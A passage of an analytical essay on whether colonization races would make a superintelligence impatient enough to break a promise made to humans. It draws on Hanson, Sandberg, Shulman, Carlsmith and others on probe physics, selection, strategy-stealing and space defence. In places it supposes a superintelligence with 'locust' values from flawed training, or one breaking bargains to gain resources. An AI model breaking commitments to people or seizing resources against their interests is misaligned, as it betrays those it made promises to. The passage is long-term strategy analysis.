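If someone could enforce claims to empty stars, the colony would not have to leave while it was still growing at 10% a year. It could keep building until growth had almost stopped, losing only the starlight it wasted in the meantime. Its discount rate would fall along with its growth, so it would become less hasty even though what it wants had not changed.

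Selection can also produce real impatience, but only when there are threats. Levine, Modica and colleagues (2011), in *Evolving to the Impatience Trap*, study a game in which farmers invest in crops, while sheriffs invest in the means of punishment and demand a payment from any farmer they meet. Punishment comes late, so an impatient farmer fears it less, and a sheriff who expects to meet such a farmer demands less.

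Impatient farmers harvest less. In one version of the game, where output is proportional to the square root of investment, a farmer who gives the next period half the weight of the current one invests a quarter as much as a patient farmer and produces half as much from that investment. But sheriffs who know the farmer is impatient also demand only a quarter as much. They can tell by watching the farmer's parents, since children inherit their parents' patience. If sheriffs are common enough, impatient farmers leave more descendants than patient ones, while sheriffs evolve toward patience.

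This mechanism has little effect in Hanson's model because colonists who invade an occupied oasis lose more than they gain. It might matter if colonies could threaten to destroy one another from a distance, because a lineage known to ignore threats of later punishment would then be harder to exploit.

### Founders and their distant descendants

Selection helps predict what kind of colonizers will be at the frontier after many generations. But the superintelligence that made a promise to humans is at the origin, before that selection has happened. Its preferences come from how it was built and what has happened to it since, not from a long race among its ancestors.

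The filter also works slowly. The cautious lineage in the previous section, which aims 62 light-years away instead of 69, is only about 2.5 light-years behind after the faster lineage's first generation. It falls one full hop behind after about 5,800 years, or 28 of the faster lineage's generations.

Selection can also act only on the kinds of colonist that exist. Blume and Easley quote the economist Armen Alchian, who compared competition between firms to a race that the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". The first leaders of a colonization wave may likewise be in little hurry, as long as the other colonists are in even less. Hanson accepts that some colonists might be happy to lose if they think winning would require giving up too much.

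Hanson makes an exception for founders who want their descendants to win. He thinks that, given enough generations, optimal behaviour could come to dominate the front even if only one or two of the first colonists want to win above all else, and sooner if many do. A superintelligence may want to fill distant galaxies with things it values, and it can do so only if its probes reach those galaxies before others take them. It could work out the best frontier strategy and adopt it without waiting for selection.

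This exception matters because it means haste can begin at home. But a founder who adopts the frontier strategy for this reason also takes on the patience it requires. Such a founder will wait any length of time for a return that arrives at the front, and won't launch in earnest until growth at home has begun to slow.

A superintelligence in a colonization race still wants material early even if it waits to launch, because it could invest that material at home in the meantime. But a superintelligence with no rivals would want material just as soon if it had the same opportunity to invest. The discount on later material comes from fast growth, not from the race, and it falls when growth slows.

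### Which benefits keep up

A founder that wants to win therefore needs to know where the benefits of its bargain will arise. Suppose they arise at a point that moves outward at speed $u$, measured as a fraction of light speed. With each year that passes, they lose 10% through delay and regain 30% times $u$ through their better position. The effective discount rate is

$$r = g\left(1 - \frac{u}{w}\right) = 0.10 - 0.30u.$$

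Keeping the bargain in the first section brought in 1 a year, while breaking it brought a one-off gain of 20. At the frontier's discount rates, the value of keeping it depends on how fast the benefits move.

| Where the benefits arise | Effective discount rate | Value of 1 a year for ever |
|---|---|---|
| On Earth | 10% | 10 |
| At a point moving at 1/6 of light speed | 5% | 20 |
| At a point moving at 1/4 of light speed | 2.5% | 40 |
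| At the front, moving at 1/3 of light speed | 0% | No finite limit |

The same agent would break the bargain if all its benefits stayed on Earth and keep it if they arose at the front. (The table assumes that the race never ends and that the rates stay constant. A real race would stop when the unclaimed space ran out, so the last value would be very large rather than infinite.)

Most of what people could make for a superintelligence would stay behind the colonization front, so the superintelligence would discount it at the local rate. Goods can leave Earth, but like the stored seed, they would have to catch up with the front, and most would be lost on the way.

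Knowledge can keep up with the front because signals travel at the speed of light. If the front is 1,000 light-years away when someone on Earth makes a discovery, a message reaches it 1,500 years later, and the sender can easily repeat the message if part of it gets lost. Hanson suggests that Result 7 may be useful in later models of how colonists would invest in research. In his own model, technology has stopped improving, so Earth would have few discoveries to send, and a superintelligence may not need human researchers to make them.

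News of whether the superintelligence kept its promise can also overtake the colonization front. That news matters there only if someone at the front needs to trust the superintelligence or its descendants. Colonies at the edge interact little, so a good reputation may barely help them. It could help more in one of the cooperating threads from Hanson's 2008 chapter, where colonists rely on their partners not to land at stars they have agreed to leave alone.

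## What extra speed costs and when waiting is faster

A founder that wants its descendants at the front can always use extra material, but the benefit depends on how much sooner its probes arrive. No probe can outrun light, so the time saved shrinks quickly as probes get faster. Taking humans' resources might decide the race if doubling a founder's resources halved the journey time, but the light-speed limit rules that out for probes that are already fast.

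### Turning mass into speed

In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg imagines a civilization with the best technology that physics allows, including the ability to turn matter completely into energy. It builds probes from a fraction $f$ of its mass $R$ and converts the rest into energy to launch them. Since mass $m$ contains energy $mc^2$, where $c$ is the speed of light, the energy available for the launch is $(1-f)Rc^2$.

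A moving probe of mass $m$ has kinetic energy $(\gamma-1)mc^2$. Here $\gamma$ is the Lorentz factor, $1/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, which is 1 at rest and grows without limit as the speed $v$ approaches $c$. The probes have a total mass of $fR$, so

$$(\gamma-1)fRc^2 = (1-f)Rc^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{f}, \qquad v = c\sqrt{1-f^2}.$$

If the civilization keeps half its mass as probes, then $f = 0.5$ and the speed is $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.87 of light speed. Burning more of the mass gives the following speeds.

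| Mass burned | Mass left as probes | Speed (light = 1) | Arrival after a light signal over 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.44 | 1,290 years |
| 50% | 50% | 0.87 | 155 years |
| 75% | 25% | 0.97 | 33 years |
| 90% | 10% | 0.995 | 5 years |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99995 | 18 days |

Raising the share of mass burned for speed from 50% to 90% saves 150 years but leaves only a fifth as much mass in probes. Raising it to 99% saves another five years and cuts the remaining probe mass to a tenth.

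Falling returns alone don't stop a race. If the star goes to whoever lands first, a five-year lead is enough to win it, and the time saved grows with distance. Over a billion light-years, going from 90% to 99% of the speed of light saves five million years. A racer that could keep buying speed might therefore burn nearly everything. Whether it can depends on what happens to the probe in flight and on arrival.

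### Brakes, dust and radiation

A probe has to stop when it arrives. With an ideal rocket that turns its fuel entirely into light, it must set out with 3.7 times the mass of its payload to brake from 0.87 of light speed, and about 20 times to brake from 0.995. Combining this with the launch energy gives a simple formula for the total mass used per unit of payload delivered:

$$\gamma\sqrt{\frac{1+v/c}{1-v/c}} = \frac{1}{1-v/c}.$$

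Delivering one tonne takes 2 tonnes at half the speed of light, 100 tonnes at 99% and 1,000 tonnes at 99.9%. Halving the remaining gap to light speed doubles the tonnage required.

With the fusion rocket in *Space races*, braking from 0.87 of light speed multiplies the starting mass by about 64,000, compared with 3.7 for a perfect rocket. When the probe is already close to light speed, each halving of the remaining gap multiplies the total energy needed by about 26. A probe could save fuel by braking against a galaxy's magnetic field, and on very long trips the expansion of the universe also slows it.

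Dust also limits a probe's speed. Sandberg assumes that a probe survives a collision only if the impact energy is less than the energy needed to break all the probe's chemical bonds, which is about 66 million joules per kilogram for diamond. A one-kilogram probe that might hit a 2.5-microgram grain must therefore stay below about 63% of light speed. A ten-kilogram probe can travel at up to about 97%, but takes ten times as much energy to launch at any given speed. Typical interstellar grains are more than a million times lighter than 2.5 micrograms, and astronomers don't know how many large ones there are.

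At high speed, even thin gas is dangerous because it strikes the probe as a beam of protons. At 87% of light speed, the beam delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than thirty times the power of sunlight at Earth. A cube one metre across would heat to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed. A rod one metre long with a front of one square centimetre could reach 99.995% before it got that hot.

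A racer can offset some of these risks by sending spare probes. As with Hanson's seeds, the number needed for one survivor grows exponentially with distance if the danger per light-year is constant. The number is about $e^{\sigma L\rho}$, where $\sigma$ is the area of the probe's front, $L$ is the distance and $\rho$ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. A racer needs 3 probes when the exponent is 1, about 22,000 when it is 10 and ten trillion when it is 30. Sandberg calls this constraint "relatively binary", meaning that either a few spares are enough or no realistic number is.

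Together, these limits give any design a top speed. A heavier probe can carry a thicker shield and go somewhat faster, but shielding against dust does not remove the heat and radiation. Once a racer's probes are flying as fast as their materials can bear, it can use extra resources only to send more copies, in the hope that one gets through or arrives slightly ahead of a rival's.

### When waiting is faster

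Below the top speed, a racer can also gain speed by improving its technology, which takes time. Let one probe leave now at speed $v_1$ for a target at distance $L$, and another leave $d$ years later at a higher speed $v_2$. The later probe arrives first if

$$\frac{L}{v_1} > d + \frac{L}{v_2}.$$

For probes near light speed, the years saved roughly equal the distance in light-years multiplied by the gain in speed as a fraction of light speed. Over a billion light-years, a gain of one billionth of light speed therefore makes up for a year's wait. Over 1,000 light-years, the gain has to be a thousandth of light speed. A probe that could leave now for Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, at 20% of light speed would have to reach about 21% to make up for a year's delay.

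Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, applies the same reasoning to human spaceflight. The "incentive trap" is the risk that a later, faster probe overtakes an earlier one. He estimates that the top speed of human vehicles has doubled about every 15 years since 1804. If this continued, a trip that would take 100 years with today's probe would finish earliest if we waited 33 years to launch, arriving about 55 years from now. The flight would then take 22 years, and waiting another year would shorten it by less than a year. For the same reason, waiting doesn't help with any trip that already takes less than about 22 years. Heller doesn't claim that the trend will continue, and speed cannot keep doubling once it passes half that of light.

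Over intergalactic distances the best wait could be much longer. A probe sent a billion light-years at 99% of light speed arrives ten million years after a light signal. If engineers could halve the remaining gap to light speed every 15 years, the probe would arrive earliest if they waited about 280 years to launch it. Its speed would then be within 22 billionths of light speed, but dust or heat would probably have stopped the progress long before that. A racer should therefore wait until its probes are close to their top speed and then launch, since each further year of delay would make them arrive about a year later.

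Sandberg infers that rational competitors may hold back until their technology is mature. In a race, preparation can therefore be more useful than leaving early. While it prepares, a superintelligence may gain more by keeping a bargain that brings it useful research than by breaking it to get fuel, but only while humans have useful research to offer.

A racer that waits to launch still wants material early to invest at home. In the forum discussion *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one contributor argues that a one-year gap in starting to grow a self-replicating industry would be decisive, and compares it to the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century.

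### Every reachable galaxy from one solar system

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate how much such an industry would need. They ask whether a single solar system could send probes to every galaxy in the reachable universe, meaning the galaxies a probe leaving now could ever reach despite the accelerating expansion of space.

The probe in "Eternity in six hours" carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and other equipment from local material. The paper assumes the replicator weighs 30 grams, since a one-gram acorn can build a tree and a few grams of storage would hold the replicator's data. The paper's upper bound for the weight is 500 tonnes, from a cautious design published in 1980.

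The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Robots build it by taking Mercury apart. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power from each batch of collectors to mine material for the next, so the work speeds up exponentially. Even with five years to process each batch, Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of its mass goes in the last four.

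Fixed launchers then fire the probes, which carry fuel only for braking. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the collectors capture a third of the Sun's output and half of that energy ends up in the probes. The last two columns of the table show how long the swarm would need to power all the launches.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed (light = 1) | Probe mass with 30 g replicator | Galaxies in reach | Time with 30 g replicators | Time with 500 t replicators |
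|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.50 | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.80 | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99 | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Even 11,400 years is short next to the millions or billions of years the probes spend in flight. On arrival, each replicator builds its own swarm and sends probes to the stars of its new galaxy. Unlike Hanson's long chain of short hops, this takes only two or three rounds of launches to reach nearly every star.

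The estimate allows two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 99% of light speed, where about 31 should be enough for one to survive the longest trip. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the density of large dust grains, so if these grains were ten times as common, the longest trips at 99% of light speed would each need hundreds of trillions of probes instead of about 31. Armstrong and Sandberg say that reaching beyond our local group of galaxies would then become "problematic".

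Probes can also reach farther by stopping on the way, and slower probes gain the most. As space expands, a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it. According to *Space races*, a probe launched at half the speed of light can reach 86% farther, and so about 6.4 times the volume, if it stops every billion years to refuel and accelerate again.

### How much of the cosmic commons a race would burn

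*Space races* concludes that fast settlement need not waste a large share of the resources it reaches. By its figures, the mass of one solar system is enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes at 96% of light speed to each of the $10^{22}$ stars in the reachable universe.

The opposing argument is that the energy needed to accelerate a probe grows without limit as the probe approaches light speed, and that carrying fuel for braking makes it heavier. If one racer launches at 99% of light speed, its rival must launch at 99.9%, and so on until both have used almost all their resources for propulsion.

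The premises of this argument are correct, but the formula for the mass required shows that they don't lead to large waste. A Sun-like star has a mass of about $2 \times 10^{27}$ tonnes. To use all of it to deliver one tonne with ideal rockets, a racer would have to come within $5 \times 10^{-28}$ of light speed. Dust and radiation would destroy the probe long before it got that fast. Worse rockets need more mass to reach a given speed, but they also make it sensible to travel more slowly.

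*Relativistic Colonization*, a blog post that responds to Armstrong and Sandberg, describes another way to burn the commons. Instead of coasting, its probes gather matter along the way, reproduce in flight and carry societies that work on going faster. To use stationary matter, they must bring it up to their own speed by throwing other matter backwards. The faster they go, the more they have to throw away, and the harder it becomes for anyone behind them to use what is left. The author expects this to consume a large share of the resources in reach, perhaps most of them. A commenter objects that going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes a huge amount of energy and saves little time, so a probe that flew straight at 99% would beat a slightly faster one that made detours for fuel. The author accepts that detours matter, but still expects probes on the same route to compete for speed.

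The two sides disagree about whether spending more resources still wins a larger share of space once it no longer increases speed. Sandberg assumes it mostly doesn't. In his model, one surviving probe is enough to claim a target, and the claim is safe because its owner could destroy the resources rather than let an invader have them. The exception is racers already at top speed, who might send huge numbers of probes as "lottery tickets".

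If the lottery is the normal case, waste can be very large. Let two equal racers compete for a prize worth $V$, each with a chance of winning equal to its share of their total spending. A racer that spends $x$ against a rival's $y$ expects to gain

$$V\frac{x}{x+y} - x.$$

Each does best by spending $V/4$, so together they burn half the value of the prize. With ten equal racers the total is 90%.

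But racers can burn only the resources they already have, so two racers in one solar system can't burn a galaxy. To waste most of the reachable universe, colonies would have to keep burning their newly settled stars in races for the next ones. If colonization takes two or three rounds of launches, most colonies have no unclaimed stars left to race for. Colonies would also need to burn their stars quickly. The Sun radiates about one part in 15 billion of its mass as light in 1,000 years, so a colony that could only collect light would use very little of its star during a short race.

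Sandberg's conclusion therefore seems right for the first wave of launches from a single origin. Colonists could still waste a lot if probes have to travel in many short hops, and if the number of probes decides who keeps each star. Hanson's model doesn't show whether they would, because it doesn't include an estimate of the share of all resources they consume.

### Saving energy for a colder universe

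*Space races* warns that a race may push colonists to use resources early that would be far more valuable later, even if launching itself uses few of them. It puts the possible loss at a factor of $10^{30}$.

A computer that erases one bit of information must release at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. The coldest thing available over the long run is the radiation that fills space, which is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In roughly 1.4 trillion years, the expansion of the universe will have cooled it to its minimum of about $2.7 \times 10^{-30}$ degrees. The same energy could then erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits, according to Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. A civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should therefore claim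 its territory early, then wait for the universe to cool before computing.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) dispute this in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They point out that a computer doesn't have to release its heat into space. A civilization can erase bits by using up the temperature differences between things in the universe, and it gets the same number of erasures whenever it does this. It has no reason to start waiting before it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to one temperature.

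If this is right, using resources early doesn't generally lose a factor of $10^{30}$. But Bennett and colleagues make an exception for heat that escapes into space while space is still warm, which they compare to eating seed corn. A racer that fires rockets and lets its waste heat escape might fall under this exception, and the fuel it burns for thrust is also gone, whatever the temperature.

Even with the full factor, a race that burns a millionth of the available energy reduces later computation by only a millionth, because the factor multiplies the value of the energy a civilization saves as well as the energy it burns. The warning applies to colonists who use up most of what they hold, for example in a war.

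Neither paper gives a reason to claim territory slowly. Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilization to expand before it sleeps, and Bennett and colleagues argue that the falling temperature of space is another reason to take control of as much matter as possible, even if it is already cold and inert.

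## Whether selection would produce commons-burners

In Hanson's model, the frontier fills up with colonists who use everything for expansion, because lineages that spend resources on anything else fall behind. This requires many generations and colonists who differ from one another. It also requires that caring about other things puts a colonist at a real disadvantage and that nobody can reserve empty stars. If any of these conditions fails, colonists may still hurry to claim space, but they needn't burn most of its resources.

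### How much room selection has

Carl Shulman, who researches AI and the long-term future, tested the argument in 2012 with a thought experiment. Two neighbouring civilizations start colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts value only expanding and consuming as fast as possible. Shulman asked how much the Eudaimonians' aim of creating happy lives would slow their probes.

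He estimated that the Eudaimonians would lose about one part in a trillion of their speed. A probe that can found a colony needs an AI to run it, star maps and a large library of technology. An extra instruction to create happy lives once the race is over might enlarge this data by one part in a billion. The engines, shielding and machinery probably weigh far more than the data, so the effect on speed would be smaller still. After ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which a fast probe covers in less than four days.

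A four-day gap could still matter if each star goes to whoever lands first. Shulman expects random delays to outweigh so small a gap. Speed differences of only one part in ten billion would give each probe's arrival date a standard deviation of one year, and the Eudaimonians would then win 49.7% of the stars that both sides aim for. If the standard deviation were one day, they would win only 0.5%.

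The slower side also benefits from starting somewhere else. Shulman puts the two civilizations ten light-years apart, so each is closer to half of the distant galaxies, by up to ten light-years. The Eudaimonians lose only those targets where their speed penalty outweighs this head start. The table shows their share if every arrival were perfectly predictable. (It ignores the expansion of space and assumes that both sides fly close to light speed.)

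| Speed penalty | Gap after ten billion light-years | Eudaimonian share at that distance | Eudaimonian share of the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 49.95% | 49.96% |
| 1 in ten billion | 1 light-year | 45% | 46% |
| 1 in a billion | 10 light-years | 0% | 12.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 light-years | 0% | 0.01% |

Shulman's conclusion is therefore sensitive to his figure of a trillion, at least if there are no random delays. With random delays of about 1,000 years, even a penalty of one in 100 million would leave the Eudaimonians with about 47% of the farthest galaxies. Two AIs that launched together from the same solar system would have no head start in any direction, so the slower one would have to rely on such delays.

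Shulman accepts that any penalty would eventually be decisive if unclaimed resources were endless. Over a trillion trillion light-years, a penalty of one part in a trillion would leave the slower probes a trillion light-years behind, and the faster ones would have surrounded them long before then. But the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has to end within billions of light-years.

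This protects colonists from tiny disadvantages but not from larger ones. Hanson's short hops still allow a lot of selection. If each hop covers 69 light-years, as in the earlier example, colonists need about 1,450 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. A lineage 0.1% slower than its rivals would be a full hop behind after 69,000 light-years, before it reached the other side. A lineage slower by one part in a trillion would have to travel 69 trillion light-years to fall as far behind.

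The amount of selection depends mostly on how far one probe can travel, which is uncertain for the reasons given in the previous section. If probes can fly directly from one galaxy to another, two or three rounds of launches settle nearly every star, leaving almost no opportunity for selection. If dust makes such flights hopeless, colonists could go through more than 14 million generations in crossing a billion light-years.

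### Where locusts would come from

Selection also needs colonists whose goals differ. Animals differ from their parents partly because reproduction copies genes imperfectly. Shulman points out that computers can compare several copies of their data and repair errors, so a probe's goals may hardly mutate.

Suppose the goals fill a billion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during the flight. A single copy would arrive with about 1,000 errors. If the probe carries seven copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, the result is wrong only where at least four copies have failed. Of $10^{22}$ probes, one for each star in the reachable universe, about 350 million would still arrive with an error somewhere in their goals. With eleven copies, the expected number is less than 0.01. (This assumes that the copies fail independently. A majority vote is no help against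 a design flaw that all of them share.)

Goals can also change without copying errors. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi thinks that advanced AI could preserve complicated values indefinitely, because it need not age or die and could restore an earlier version of itself if its goals drifted. But he also describes digital minds that are easy to copy and to modify for particular jobs. In uncontrolled competition, they might evolve quickly and lose whatever didn't help them work, much as whales and dolphins lost their feet.

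The same technology could therefore prevent change or speed it up. A colonist who cares about the distant future has a strong reason to use it to prevent change, since modified descendants might not carry out the colonist's plans. In a public talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noted that some agents may not care what their successors want, so they don't spend resources on keeping values stable. He also suggested that agents who pursue power for other reasons might begin to want it for its own sake. If this makes them better competitors, selection could favour many small steps toward locust values, even if nobody intended that result.

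Without mutation or modification, selection can only change the proportions of the kinds of colonist that set out, and a small advantage takes many generations to have a large effect. Suppose locusts make up 1% of the founders and found 10% more colonies per generation than everyone else. They would be only 1.3% of the population after three generations, but more than 99% after 100. After a race with two or three rounds of launches, the population would therefore still look much like the founders.

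Shulman thinks human societies are unlikely to launch locusts, probes that make more probes for no further purpose. The first probes would require a huge mobilization of resources, and few people would support a project with no other aim. They would more readily support probes that also helped to defend them or sent back information. But a superintelligence that already controlled enough industry would not need anyone's support, so this argument doesn't apply to one that has locust values because its training went wrong.

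### Racing first and using the resources later

Competition can also change what people do without changing what they want. Assadi's example is the spread of agriculture. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. He calls the large-scale version an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

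The Eudaimonians could likewise adopt the locusts' methods while keeping their own aims. Shulman argues that they should expand at almost the maximum speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then use their resources to create happy lives. The colonists may be able to stop racing at that point because nothing will be left to claim, whereas a hunter-gatherer who took up farming could not safely go back to foraging while neighbours still wanted the land.

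Hanson replied in the comments that this could work. Colonists who control a large share of the initial frontier could end up with a large share of the resources that remain unburnt. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use an oasis for their own purposes only once it had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

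Shulman's argument seems stronger. In Hanson's own model, colonists gain an advantage by acting as if they were very patient, so a frontier lineage would already need most of the self-control that the plan requires. It would also have to switch from racing to settling at the right time, but the earlier example suggests that this moment comes soon, because a seed that leaves an oasis 300 years late has only about one chance in ten trillion of catching up with the front.

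At that point the Eudaimonians should burn a whole star system on one more seed only if success would win them more than ten trillion systems, as many as dozens of galaxies contain. That might be worth trying early in the race, but Shulman points out that it stops being worthwhile as the reachable universe fills up, because each successful seed has fewer places left to colonize. Colonists with another use for the last few oases would then have no reason to burn them.

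Colonists would lose little even if they delayed a few centuries at each oasis, since a star like the Sun shines for billions of years. They would lose much more if they dismantled their stars to build rockets during that time. But the Eudaimonians would do this only when they expected to gain more than they burned, so they might lose something under the plan without becoming locusts.

Another commenter raised a harder problem. If the Eudaimonians can't defend an oasis with only a small share of their resources, they may have to keep putting everything into weapons after the race is over. Shulman thought the great distances between stars would help them. If they still expected an attack, they could give up plans that take trillions of years and use their resources quickly. That would be a form of impatience, but one caused by the threat of theft rather than a preference for burning the commons.

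### Agents who want the burning itself

Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often conflate when discussing competition. In the first, everyone wastes resources by racing to colonize the universe, though all would prefer to go more slowly. Coordination could help because everyone would gain from an agreement that worked. Even if one rival wanted paperclips and the other wanted happy people, both would prefer to have more galaxies left at the end.

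The other problem is that one of the parties may want the waste. Locusts gain nothing from an agreement to slow down, because they value only expanding and consuming as fast as possible. Carlsmith compares cooperating with them to cooperating with a leopard. A Eudaimonian who holds back in the hope that the locusts will do the same loses ground to them.

He connects this to the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed in a 2019 essay. The assumption is that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage in a competition, because they can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. The name comes from a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could use it instead, so the second player can't have one.

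Shulman's plan is a case of strategy-stealing. The Eudaimonians copy the locusts until the last step, when they use what they have gained. This works against a paperclip maker, which also needs something left at the end. It may fail against locusts, because some of their strategies destroy what the Eudaimonians are racing for.

In Carlsmith's example, locusts arrive in a new galaxy and burn it to get to the next one 1% faster. Suppose a race runs through 100 galaxies in a row, and burning each galaxy is the only way to be first at the next. A Eudaimonian can copy the locusts, win the whole race and end up with one intact galaxy, or refuse and keep the first galaxy but lose the other 99. Either choice saves at most 1% of the galaxies, and the locusts are satisfied with both outcomes.

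The physics in the previous section makes this case less likely. For a probe at 99% of light speed, going 1% faster means reaching 99.99%. If a launcher at home supplies the energy for speeding up, and the probe carries an ideal rocket only for braking, the extra speed raises the mass needed to deliver one tonne from 100 tonnes to 10,000. This is tiny compared with a galaxy, so the Eudaimonians could easily match it. Beyond some speed, dust and heat would prevent both sides from going faster. Locusts have a lasting advantage only if they can keep turning enormous resources into slightly better odds of winning, for example by sending huge numbers of spare probes or building weapons.

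Carlsmith lists other ways strategy-stealing might fail. Some agents refuse to lie or steal, some have fragile humans to protect, and some want to think carefully before they act. A reader of the talk added that a race to launch probes would especially disadvantage the careful ones. These differences matter even if there are no locusts. For example, a superintelligence that won't break its promises can't copy a rival that gets ahead by breaking them.

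When an audience member pressed him on this, Carlsmith admitted that locusts were a slightly unfair choice of opponent. Strategy-stealing would be a very surprising claim if it had to hold against every possible set of values, and a search over possible competitors might never produce the worst one. A locust's advantage matters only if somebody creates a locust or competition produces one.

Another reader estimated that leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. The reader put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at perhaps 80%, and seems to have counted everything as lost in the remaining cases. The estimate also appears to leave out any galaxies that locusts would claim first. Easy defence would protect those galaxies too, so others would still need to reach them before the locusts did. If locusts won half of the galaxies in the initial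 race, the expected loss would be 60%.

### Whether defence beats attack

The reader who made this estimate used "easy defence" to mean that whoever reaches resources first can protect them from others with little effort. Distance favours the defender, as in Hanson's model, because the defender can build on the spot while an attacker has to send everything across light-years.

In the November 2025 essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Beren Millidge imagines a war between two civilizations, each controlling its own galaxy. Both can use their whole galaxy's energy and have nearly all the technology that known physics allows. Millidge concludes that defence has a fairly strong advantage if the two sides are equally capable and paranoid.

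A defender benefits from being hard to find. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that also covers risks from advanced technology, compares attacking a widely scattered civilization to searching for a needle in a haystack the size of a galaxy. An attacker could widen a laser beam to cover more space, but the beam would soon be too weak to do serious damage. The attacker could also launch solid objects at a large fraction of light speed. One kilogram at 99% of light speed carries about as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT.

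Such an object gives little warning, since it follows close behind the light from its own launch. If it comes from ten light-years away, the defender has about 37 days. A space habitat that changes its speed by one metre per second could be 3,200 kilometres from its predicted position by then, and the object would miss unless it could steer. A planet on a predictable orbit can't dodge, so scattered settlers are much safer than settlers on a planet like Earth.

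An unsigned critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, argues that Millidge's conclusion probably holds despite errors in the argument for it. According to the critique, Millidge assumes that a laser with an opening 1,000 kilometres wide could hit a spot a few hundred kilometres across in another galaxy. But after 2.5 million light-years, a beam of visible light from such a laser would have spread to about 29 million kilometres wide. The critique says the laser would have to be at least 100 billion kilometres wide to hit so small a spot, but the formula it uses gives about 50 million kilometres. With either figure, the weapon is harder to build than Millidge supposed, which helps the defender.

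The same critique's more important objection is to the assumption that the two sides are equal. Distant, equal rivals may well fail to conquer each other, but in a colonization race one side is often older, richer or better prepared. A newly landed seed would have little to defend itself with. Two AIs in one solar system would also be within hours of each other at light speed, so they could not count on the protection that distance gives galaxies.

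Defence may also lower a settler's output. The structures that make the best use of a star's light may be large and slow to move, so they would be easy targets. A settler who expects to be attacked might have to break them up into scattered, less productive habitats. Some military theorists think that attackers have the advantage in space because a defender there has nowhere to hide, no fortified ground and no nearby base. The lack of a nearby base, however, applies more to forces operating far from home than to a colony that can draw on a whole star system.

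These comparisons don't cover a weapon that destroys everything. Physicists have considered whether empty space could collapse into a different state, in a wave that would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. The reader who gave an 80% chance that defence is easier also guessed that there was perhaps a 40% chance that advanced agents could trigger such a collapse. The reader treated this as a separate danger because it would not win anyone resources, but even a settler who could hold off any invasion would have no defence against it.

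If stars are easy to defend, colonists who hold one can stop worrying about rivals and use it at their own pace, as Shulman's plan requires. But easy defence also gives everyone more reason to hurry beforehand, because arriving second is worth nothing if nobody can take a star from its first owner. A superintelligence that expects easy defence might therefore become impatient during the race and very patient afterwards. As the first section showed, a bargain can survive this if the race is short and the later patience is great enough.

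### Agreeing on claims before anyone leaves

Rivals would have no reason to hurry if they could divide the stars in advance and trust one another to respect the division. Assadi considers three conditions that might keep competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but have bad long-run effects. Independent powers could agree to avoid such practices. Or defence could be so easy that each community could ignore the others.

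Assadi also shows how to turn these conditions into a minimum probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance of no world government, a 50% chance of no strong agreement in that case, and a 20% chance that defence is not easy enough if both are missing. The chance that all three conditions fail is then 5%. If competition is bound to decide the future whenever all three fail, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 5%. Assadi uses these numbers only as an illustration. He argues that anyone who dismisses the danger must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

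A world government or a single dominant AI could be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. A singleton could assign stars or delay all launches until it had a plan, and it would face no race at home. Assadi warns that a world government might rule for a million years and then break up, which would leave most of the future to competition. But if defence is easy and goals don't drift, the singleton may only have to last until its probes have settled the stars.

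Hanson thinks control has to come early, before colonists get too far away. In the earlier example, the first colony is 69 light-years from home and launches more seeds about 69 years after the colonists arrive. Police who fly at the same speed can arrive before that launch if they leave home within 69 years of the colonists. If they can fly at 60% of light speed instead of 50%, they have 92 years. They must also arrive before the colony is strong enough to resist them, so they may have much less time than that. Once probes leave at their top speed and fly straight to another galaxy, police can't catch them at all, so any control has to come before launch.

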